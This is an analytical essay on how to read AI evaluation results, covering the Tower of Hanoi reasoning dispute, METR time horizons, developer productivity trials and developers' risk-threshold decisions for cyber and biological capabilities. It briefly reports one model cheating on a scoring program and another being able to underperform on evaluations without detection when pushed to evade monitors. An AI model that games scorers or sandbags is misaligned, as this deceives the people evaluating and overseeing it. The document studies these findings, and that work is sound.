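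Most of the argument was about the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disc can move at a time, and a larger disc cannot sit on a smaller one. To move n discs, the player first moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, then moves the largest disc, then moves the n − 1 on top of it. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles its length. The models had to list every move, and one illegal move counted as failure.

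Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the longest answers would exceed the models' output limits. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Lawsen first put the length of a move at five tokens and later corrected it to ten.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens at five a move | Tokens at ten a move |
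|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 1,275 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 5,115 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 20,475 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 40,955 | 81,910 |
| 14 | 16,383 | 81,915 | 163,830 |

With the corrected figure, the longest solution that fits within the limit is the one for 12 discs. If a model also listed all the moves once in its reasoning, even that solution would be too long. Failures above 12 discs are therefore no evidence about reasoning, and Shojaee and colleagues have removed those sizes from their revised paper.

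But the models began to collapse at seven or eight discs, where a solution requires at most a few thousand tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models chose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This may explain some failures, but stopping early would not produce wrong moves. Shojaee and colleagues typically found the first wrong move around move 40 or 50 with eight discs and around move 100 with ten.

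Lawsen's other main objection was that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a boat for three, the puzzle is impossible for six or more pairs, yet the original study included such puzzles and marked the models wrong. The revised paper keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Shojaee and colleagues reply that their models mostly collapsed at three pairs anyway, where the solution takes just 11 moves.

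That reply is correct about the models tested, but a different model did better. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions of the puzzle. It had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, and it also solved 100 pairs with a boat for four. The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds, because a larger boat makes the puzzle much easier. The model did worst with five pairs and a boat for three.

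### Whether the models failed to reason or failed to carry out a plan

Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, and reported very high accuracy. He ran only a few trials, and the models may have remembered the standard solution, which is famous, so their success is as ambiguous as the original failures.

Shojaee and colleagues found that giving the models the solution method made almost no difference, and took this as further evidence of a limitation in reasoning. However, it also suggests that the models' main difficulty was following a method for hundreds of moves, rather than finding one. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models both the plan and the knowledge they needed for long tasks, and attributed the remaining failures to mistakes in execution.

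If a model has an independent 1% chance of a mistake on each move in the Tower of Hanoi, its first mistake will come after about 100 moves on average. It will complete the 255 moves for eight discs only about 8% of the time, and the 1,023 moves for ten discs about once in 29,000 attempts. Accuracy would collapse even though the model was equally good at every move. Early mistakes are therefore what we would expect from occasional slips, but they are strong evidence against the output limit as an explanation.

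Some of Apple's results don't fit a constant rate of slips. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 discs but after move 100 with ten, so it seems to have been less accurate per move on the larger puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-R1 without the usual randomness in its choice of words, and its accuracy still collapsed. But this rules out only one source of slips, since a model can make mistakes without that randomness.

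Later experiments mostly support the explanation that the failures come from slips. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gave models an explicit method for ten discs and relabelled the discs at random so that they couldn't repeat a memorised answer. The failures fitted a formula in which small random errors accumulate. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, which removes the problem of output length, and it still began to fail at around eight discs. They attribute this partly to a cognitive limitation. But the model still had to get every move right, so errors could still add up.

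*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used a separate model call for each move, discarded answers that showed signs of trouble, and took votes on the rest until one answer was far enough ahead. The system solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Because the model relied on an elaborate harness, this doesn't show that it could have written out the solution alone. It does show that a model can be accurate enough on single moves for voting to remove the remaining errors.

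The evidence supports the claim that the models Apple tested could not reliably carry out a few hundred moves on their own, but not the claim that they could not reason, unless "reasoning" includes executing a long procedure without error. Most people would probably fail that test too if they had to write out the 255 moves for eight discs without touching the discs. Anyone citing the collapse as evidence about a 2026 model should first run the puzzle on that model, because cutting the error rate per move from 1% to 0.1% would raise the chance of solving the eight-disc puzzle from 8% to 77%.

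## Checking whether test results carry over to real work

Most people who cite a benchmark score care about something outside the benchmark, such as whether a firm could manage with fewer programmers. A score helps answer that question only if it predicts results outside the test (predictive validity). A test that resembles real work (ecological validity) doesn't necessarily do this. For example, a lifelike office simulation might predict nothing about real offices. A vocabulary quiz might still predict who does well in a sales job, even though it looks nothing like selling.

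The first step in checking such a claim is to name the outcome and how someone would count it. "AI makes programmers more productive" could mean that they spend less time on each task, submit more changes, or release more software that people want. The next step is to find a study that measured that outcome and compare the study with the test. The two may differ in their tasks, the people doing them, and the standard of success. Sometimes only the standard differs, as when METR had maintainers judge code that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. If nobody has measured the outcome, the claim is a forecast and should be worded as one.

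### Sound steps that do not join

People usually argue from a score to a capability, and from the capability to a use. Reynolds's example of two unconnected studies of legal work shows how both studies can be sound while the conclusion, that the reviewed memos will be reliable, is false. To add figures to the example, suppose the model answers 90% of the questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and the lawyers catch 99% of the made-up citations in the research tool's drafts. Suppose also that the tool misses a controlling case, a precedent that the court has to follow, on 20% of requests. The first study never tested searching, and the second counted only made-up citations, so both results can be true while a fifth of the memos are defective. Calling the first result evidence of "legal reasoning" doesn't support the conclusion either, because a model can reason well about the texts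 it has without finding all the texts it needs.

The argument can fail even if both studies cover the same systems and the same requests. Suppose two systems each draft 100 memos. The one with the higher benchmark score produces 10 defective memos and the other produces 40. Reviewers catch 45 of the 50 defective memos, or 90%. At that rate, we would expect them to miss one from the high scorer and four from the low scorer. But the high scorer's defects might mostly be missing cases, which are hard to notice, while the low scorer's are mostly invented cases, which are easy to check. Reviewers might then catch six of the high scorer's 10 defective memos and 39 of the low scorer's 40, so they would miss four from the high scorer and only one from the low scorer.

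Reynolds writes the correct calculation as

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B)

where B is the benchmark score, D is the state of the draft, Z is the state of the memo after review, and the sum runs over the possible states d. The reviewers' overall rate of 90% gives P(Z | D), which leaves out B. It is a safe substitute only if, once we know the state of the draft, the benchmark score tells us nothing more about whether review will work.

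A law firm can avoid relying on the benchmark by running a sample of its own requests through the tool and the reviewers, then counting the defects in the finished memos. Reynolds calls this "replacement" because the local study replaces the argument from the benchmark. The study could justify using the tool for that kind of request, but it wouldn't show that higher benchmark scores predict better work, because it covers only one product.

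### How METR turns test results into hours

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to express AI test results in units that mean something outside the test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

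ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where p is the probability of success on tasks of length t. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it gives 80%. Neither is the time for which an agent can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

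For Claude Opus 4.5 on the original set of tasks, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two points fix the curve. At 50% the left side of the equation is zero, so α equals β log₂(289). At 80% the odds of success are four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Therefore

β = 1.386 / log₂(289 / 27) = 1.386 / 3.42 ≈ 0.405

For an eight-hour (480-minute) task, the left side is 0.405 × log₂(289 / 480), or about −0.297, which corresponds to a success rate of 43%.

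| Task length for a person | Success rate the curve implies for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

Opus 4.5 fails more than a quarter of one-hour tasks, so a headline that it "can do five-hour tasks" is misleading. But it is predicted to complete more than two in five eight-hour tasks, so it is also misleading to say that it "can't do a day's work".

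The estimate is also very uncertain. METR (2026) gives an interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes for the 289-minute figure. If the slope stays the same, the success rate on eight-hour tasks could be from about 30% to 64%. On a larger set of 228 tasks, METR put the horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729. GPT-5's horizon rose 55% in the same revision, from 138 to 214 minutes. METR attributes such changes mainly to the different tasks and to random variation between runs.

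In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a graph based on 50% success doesn't address reliability. The 80% horizon partly addresses this objection, and METR has found that it follows a very similar trend. But some work needs 99% reliability. Extrapolating the curve for Opus 4.5 gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, though that figure shouldn't be taken seriously. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

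A model with a 50% average success rate can still be consistent on many individual tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learned to recognise the tasks in the first group could rely on the model for them.

### Whose hours, and on what tasks

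METR bases its human completion times on people who are new to the task. It compares these people to a new hire or a freelance contractor, and thinks an expert who knew the project would often be quicker. An agent that succeeds on half of METR's two-hour tasks may therefore succeed on half of the tasks that take an experienced employee, say, 30 minutes.

Many of the task times aren't measured. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks because it had no valid human times for them. It had measured times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to see how much this matters. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could change them by a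 factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that doubles every task's length doubles every model's horizon without changing the rate of growth. An error that grows with task length would change the trend. This could happen if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

Multiplying a task's length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute ones. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

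The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, cites differences that METR itself lists: a program can score every task, no other people or agents are involved, resources are seldom limited, and a single mistake seldom ruins a task. He concludes that the benchmark is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. That is a fair criticism of anyone who uses the graph to predict when mass unemployment will come. But METR's tasks do include debugging and training models, which people are paid to do, and field studies can measure how far success on them carries over to real work.

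### Horizons beyond the longest tasks

By 2026 the best models were solving most of METR's hardest tasks, so their horizons were hard to estimate. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from about 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein warned readers that the measurement was extremely noisy (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, but she concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her January forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year was much too low. Her reasoning is sound, because the evidence can show that a model is better than expected without showing by how much.

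Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. For instance, METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated, such as by exploiting a weakness in the scoring program. Quoting any of these figures without the scoring rule would be misleading.

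In METR's newest assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues evaluated public models on work related to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, says the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These two tasks can't establish how good AI judgement is in general, but they give reason to doubt that a long time horizon on automatically scored tasks carries over to deciding what research to do.

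### Success rates inside AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports success rates for agents on the company's own research work. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. If we place each October figure at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, a curve through the two points crosses 50% at a little over two hours. METR's lowest estimate of the horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, which by October was no longer OpenAI's strongest model, was 11.3 hours.

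Some of this difference may come from whose time is being estimated. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the company's code, its two-hour tasks would take METR's contractors much longer. A single time horizon for "AI research" would also hide differences between kinds of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

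The improvement since March is also hard to interpret. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, mentions OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. The figures understate the progress if researchers now hand over harder work, but overstate it if they have learned what agents do well and give them more of those tasks.

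In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal tasks, after his own adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes for Google's. Horizons projected from a general capability index are 33 and 41 times as long. METR didn't measure those projected horizons, so part of the gap may be an error in the projection. Ratios of horizons also look more dramatic than the underlying success rates. On a curve with the same slope as Opus 4.5's, a 33-fold gap means that agents succeed on about 34% of the tasks where the benchmark predicts 80%. That is still a big shortfall and good evidence against using benchmark hours to forecast unsupervised work inside these companies, but it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks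 wrongly.

AI may be able to do a task but still not be worth paying for. METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget below which AI achieves an improvement more cheaply than people do. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on a public project to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that each 1% gain in speed had taken contributors about 16 hours and cost roughly $2,500. Six AI models each had up to $10,000 per run to improve on an already highly optimised version, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The best run, by Claude Opus 4.8, produced a gain of about 1.5%. METR stresses that its estimate of what the human work cost is very uncertain.

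### Trials and field studies with programmers

The evidence so far concerns agents working alone, but most programmers work with an AI tool and correct it as they go. A randomised trial is the best way to find out whether the tool saves them time. METR ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. It randomly selected the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer on those tasks, although they had expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster.

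Many of the developers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of about an hour. The two results are compatible because they measure different things. The horizon compares an agent with people new to the code, and counts the agent as successful if its work passes an automatic test. The trial compared experts' work with and without AI tools, and that work had to meet their own projects' standards. The trial should now be treated as a historical result. It is strong evidence about those developers using early-2025 tools, but poor evidence about beginners or the much stronger models of late 2026.

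METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says that a longer replication was under way. Unlike the first trial, the replication suggested that AI saved time when METR published the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but the intervals for both estimates included no effect. METR also had doubts about the sample, because some developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. If those were the people and tasks that AI helps most, the trial underestimated the benefit. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions another line of work, automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts, which doesn't require anyone to give up AI.

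Field studies avoid this difficulty by studying people's work in their ordinary jobs. He et al. (July 2026) studied 802 developers and found pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase, at 2.09 times the baseline. Unless there is a suitable comparison group, this figure doesn't show how much of the rise AI caused, because new deadlines or new colleagues could also have contributed. It also doesn't show that developers got twice as much useful work done, since they may have split the same work into smaller pull requests.

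Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* adds that downloads did not rise correspondingly. The 180% is a maximum, so dividing one figure by the other would be a mistake. Citing the rise in activity as a rise in output would also be a mistake, as would citing the 30% as a measure of how well AI writes code.

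### Why strong tools can have weak effects

Suppose writing code takes 40% of the time between an idea and a release, and AI makes that step three times as fast. The other 60% is planning, review and testing, which take as long as before. The total falls to 0.6 + 0.4/3, or 73% of the original time, so a team can release about 36% more. Even if the code appeared instantly, the team could release only 67% more. A 30% rise in releases is therefore compatible with a very capable coding tool.

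Slow adoption can have the same effect. If a third of a company's programmers use AI and each of them doubles their output, the company's average output per programmer rises by only a third. The gains among users would be a much better guide to what the tool can do, provided the users weren't already the fastest programmers.

Lack of capability is still a possible explanation, even when review is slow. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take considerable effort to correct. If reviewers are slow because they keep finding such mistakes, the model's mistakes are partly causing the delay. Researchers can separate these explanations by tracking what happens to each change an agent writes. Changes that wait for weeks and are then accepted unaltered suggest a shortage of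 reviewers, whereas changes that reviewers reject or largely rewrite suggest that the model wasn't good enough.

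## Deciding whether a result crosses a risk threshold

Before releasing a model, developers have to decide whether it would help a terrorist make a weapon. They can't find out by observing the model in use, the way a company can try AI tools for a few months to see whether they speed up its programmers. The tests developers can safely run are often quite unlike the danger that worries them.

### From a threat to a verdict

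Developers usually start by describing a threat and setting a capability threshold. They then choose tests that give indirect evidence about the threat, and judge from the results whether the model has crossed the threshold. In biology, one threat that concerns OpenAI is a novice making a dangerous agent of a known kind. Its "High" threshold is the ability to give such a person meaningful help. OpenAI can't ask novices to make weapons as a test, so it looks for the steps most likely to stop them. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI hypothesises that one of the main obstacles is laboratory skill, including troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the work and rarely write down. OpenAI therefore gives its models four written tests about laboratory work and compares their scores with those of trained biologists.

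This reasoning could be wrong for several reasons. Something other than laboratory skill may stop most novices, or a written test may measure that skill badly. A model that answers questions better than an expert may also be poor at helping a beginner, who doesn't know what to ask.

The developer can conclude that the model has the capability, that it lacks it, or that the evidence can't rule it out. The consequences depend on the level. OpenAI's policy for these decisions, the *Preparedness Framework*, doesn't allow the release of a model that reaches the "High" level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For a model that reaches the higher "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

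### How the costs of error set the burden of proof

Suppose that safeguards cost C, in money, delay and frustrated users, and that they would prevent harm of H if the model has the dangerous capability. If p is the probability that it does, the safeguards are worth having when

p > C / H

If the harm would be a hundred times the cost of the safeguards, a developer should add them whenever p, the probability that the model has the capability, is above 1%. To rule the capability out, the developer has to show that p is below 1%, which is much harder than showing that the capability is probably absent. Someone who claims that the model has the capability needs evidence that makes it likely, as with any ordinary factual claim. When p is between 1% and, say, 90%, the developer can't rule the capability out and should add the safeguards.

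The same test can be good enough to support one verdict but not another. Suppose p, the probability that a model has the capability, is 10% before testing. A model with the capability would pass the test 80% of the time, and a model without it would pass 10% of the time. If the model passes, p rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%, so the model is still slightly more likely to lack the capability than to have it. If the model fails, p falls to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.81), or 2.4%, which is still too high to do without safeguards. A second failure on an independent test of the same quality would lower p to about 0.5%. But two written tests are seldom independent, because whatever hides an ability on one may hide it on the other.

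Some sceptics and some campaigners misuse these standards when they argue about AI. A sceptic who objects to safeguards because nobody has proved the danger is asking for the wrong kind of proof. Some campaigners treat a statement of uncertainty as a finding, reporting "cannot rule out" as an admission that the model is dangerous.

Developers can also say "cannot rule out" too easily, since no test brings p to zero. The phrase is informative only if the developer explains which results raised its concern and what results would remove it. Developers may also weigh delay against harm differently than the public would. They bear the losses from a delay themselves, while most of the harm from a missed capability would fall on other people, so they have an incentive to underestimate H.

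### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level in cybersecurity

OpenAI's decisions about Astra show how the evidence for a threshold can build up. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level. A model reaches this level if it can either find and develop working "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers) in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

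OpenAI based the August announcement on preliminary evaluations and expert assessments from the previous few days. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Weighing the possible harms supports these precautions, since a short pause does little harm compared with letting a model that can attack hardened systems run without proper controls.

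On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that Astra did meet the threshold. That is a positive claim, so it needs stronger evidence. Part of the evidence was Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from 41 known flaws in V8, a widely used engine for running JavaScript. OpenAI thinks contamination may have inflated this score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, and it also discovered and used two unreported flaws.

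Even the new version starts from known flaws, whereas the threshold concerns unknown ones. The most relevant evidence comes from two longer tests in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas or directions. Astra had the target's source code and could run up to 64 subagents. In 29 hours it found new flaws in a browser and built a working attack, but the experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In the other test, Astra started from an ordinary user's account and gained full control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

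An outside firm got a less clear result. Irregular, which tests AI models for offensive cyber capabilities, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successes included new attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

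The two sets of tests may have differed in how long Astra worked, how much computing power it had, or what the testers counted as "hardened". OpenAI has also withheld the names of its two targets while their makers fix the flaws, so outsiders can't yet check the results. The evidence is good that Astra can break into some well-protected software by itself, but weaker that it meets the "many" in OpenAI's definition, since the company describes only two successes against hardened targets.

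I think the designation was still reasonable. If Astra falls slightly short of Critical, OpenAI faces some delay and its customers lose some access. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. The opposite mistake could leave attackers with a tool that breaks into systems faster than anyone can repair them. The designation delays the product and restricts its most impressive feature, which is a reason to doubt that OpenAI chose it as advertising, even though "Critical" makes a model sound powerful.

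How dangerous a released model is depends on its safeguards as well as whether it crosses the threshold. When attackers used tricks to get forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% that Astra didn't refuse would still have to get past OpenAI's other filters. Anyone who claims that releasing Astra was reckless or safe has to consider those filters as well as the model's ability.

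### Claude Opus 5.5 and two levels of biological risk

Anthropic's decisions for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 illustrate the other two verdicts. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 concerns new weapons, which take rare expertise to develop. In a summary of the model's system card, Anthropic (2026) treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities but concludes that it does not reach CB-2.

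Anthropic says it treats Opus 5.5 as CB-1 because the model is broadly as capable as earlier ones that it had "conservatively" treated this way, so it would be a mistake to report that Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 can help novices make weapons. Anthropic says of Claude Mythos 5.1, an earlier and more restricted model, that it is difficult to be fully confident whether *any* model passes this threshold. The practice goes back at least to 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help, according to a summary of the model's *System card* (2025). A newer model that is at least as capable then gets the same safeguards, even though no one has shown that the danger is real. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that the number of models treated as CB-1 doesn't show how many separate findings there have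 been.

For CB-2, Anthropic had to argue that Opus 5.5 lacked a capability. The model did about as well as Mythos 5.1 on the relevant tests, and experts who probed it found the same weaknesses as before. It had trouble producing original ideas and sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on paper abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users without expertise in the area didn't notice. Anthropic concludes that these weaknesses prevent the model from replacing scarce human experts.

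How much this reassures us depends on what CB-2 requires. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from a service that tracks company policy changes, reports that Anthropic changed the threshold's wording from assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing to in effect replacing world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification. In *Claude Fable 5*, a later system card that also covers Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2 but said that, without safeguards, it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A model like that could plausibly have met the old wording. A model judged to be below CB-2 may therefore still be useful to people developing new weapons, and anyone who cites the verdict should say which version of the threshold it refers to.

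The verdict also relies heavily on the judgement of the experts who did the probing. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the same decision for Mythos 5.1, points out this dependence on human-intensive evaluations. Expert probing can reveal weaknesses that an automatic score would miss, but outsiders can't repeat it as they could rerun a benchmark.

Models may also act differently when they recognise a test, which weakens any argument from failure. OpenAI found that Astra, when pushed to evade its monitors, could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected. This doesn't show that Astra or Opus 5.5 did so in its ordinary tests, but it makes a low score weaker evidence of inability than it would be if models always tried their best. The problem affects claims that a model lacks a capability far more than claims that it has one, because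 a model can pretend to be unable to write a working exploit but can't produce one by pretending.

Anthropic also ruled out a third capability, the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research. It gave Opus 5.5 real engineering problems that its staff had already solved. The model scored 55.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score 85%. This is easier to assess than a general impression because the gap is large and readers can see what score would change the conclusion, though the 85% mark is a judgement. The result also applies only to the model tested, which is the most capable one Anthropic sells, so it can't support a claim about the most capable AI inside the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the company's August 2026 report, gives a score of 62.8% for an unreleased model on what appears to be the same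 test.

### Written virology tests and a laboratory trial

For the biology thresholds, a controlled experiment can help determine whether models that do well on written tests about laboratory work also help beginners in a laboratory.

Astra's scores on OpenAI's four written tests look impressive. For three of them, the threshold is roughly the 80th percentile of expert scores. For the tacit-knowledge test, it is the score experts would get if they answered each question with their most common answer.

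| Test | Threshold | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory protocols (108 questions) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge (60 questions) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished protocols (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model that refuses may know the answer. This gives an upper limit on what the model knows, which is the right figure for deciding whether to rule out a capability, but not for claiming that the model has it. On the tacit-knowledge test, the percentages correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. Astra would have passed the 80% mark if it had answered 10 of those 16 correctly, but nobody knows whether it could have.

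The comparison with experts is also rough. The threshold for unpublished protocols comes from 12 biologists and the one for published protocols from 19, so replacing one or two people could have changed either threshold noticeably. Each question in the virology test has four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out every true statement and no false one. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%. Astra's higher score shows that it is very good at this difficult test, but not necessarily that it would guide a beginner in the lab better than a virologist would. OpenAI's conclusion is suitably cautious. It treats Astra as High as a precaution and says that studies in real laboratories might change its assessment.

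An uplift trial compares what people achieve with and without a model, so it gets closer to the threat than a quiz, which can't test whether the model helps people. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) looked for such trials of dangerous capabilities at seven AI companies and found one, at Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans. However, a written plan can earn full marks even if its author couldn't do the lab work.

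Hong et al. (February 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with or without AI models from mid-2025, and recorded how many completed a core sequence of tasks. Each group had about 77 people. Four of those with a model succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of those without (6.6%).

Some readers will take this as proof that AI doesn't help novices, but the trial was too small for that. The difference is −1.4 percentage points, and its standard error is

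√(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) ≈ 0.038

or 3.8 points. A rough 95% interval for the difference therefore runs from −9 to +6 points. At the upper end, a model would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.6%, which is nearly double. At the lower end, it would make novices much worse, perhaps because they trusted bad advice. (The lower limit would put the success rate below zero, a sign that the formula is only approximate when there are so few successes.) To have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had.

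After seeing the results, Hong et al. also estimated how much a model helped with a typical individual task. This analysis includes more successes because more people complete single tasks than a whole sequence. They estimated that a model made success 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which is compatible with a moderate hindrance, no effect or a large benefit. Researchers who choose an analysis after seeing the results may also unintentionally choose one that gives a more interesting answer.

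A modest benefit on each task could compound into a large one over a sequence. If a model made each of a project's three difficult steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, and the steps were independent, the whole project would be 1.4³, or about 2.7, times as likely to succeed. The trial showed no such increase for the full sequence, but nine successes are too few to rule it out with much confidence.

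The trial therefore doesn't settle whether mid-2025 models help novices. A developer who has to rule out a doubling of the risk can't do so with these data. Someone who claims that AI already makes novices dangerous can't cite the trial as support either, and should explain why models' strong scores on written tests didn't produce an obvious effect in the laboratory. The trial does provide evidence against a dramatic effect, because a trial of this size would almost certainly have detected one if access to a model had raised the success rate to 30%.

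The trial's implications for current models are harder to judge. Comparing Astra's 55.8% with the novices' 5.2% means comparing a model from September 2026 with people who used models from mid-2025. If the novices mostly failed because their hands were unsteady or they contaminated their samples, better written advice might not help them much, and the result would be evidence about Astra too. If they failed because the models gave incorrect advice or didn't recognise a problem from a beginner's vague description, newer models could do considerably better. The trial is best used as a baseline for a larger one with current models, and as a warning against treating a quiz score as a measure of what a beginner can do.

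### Asking the staff when the tests are saturated

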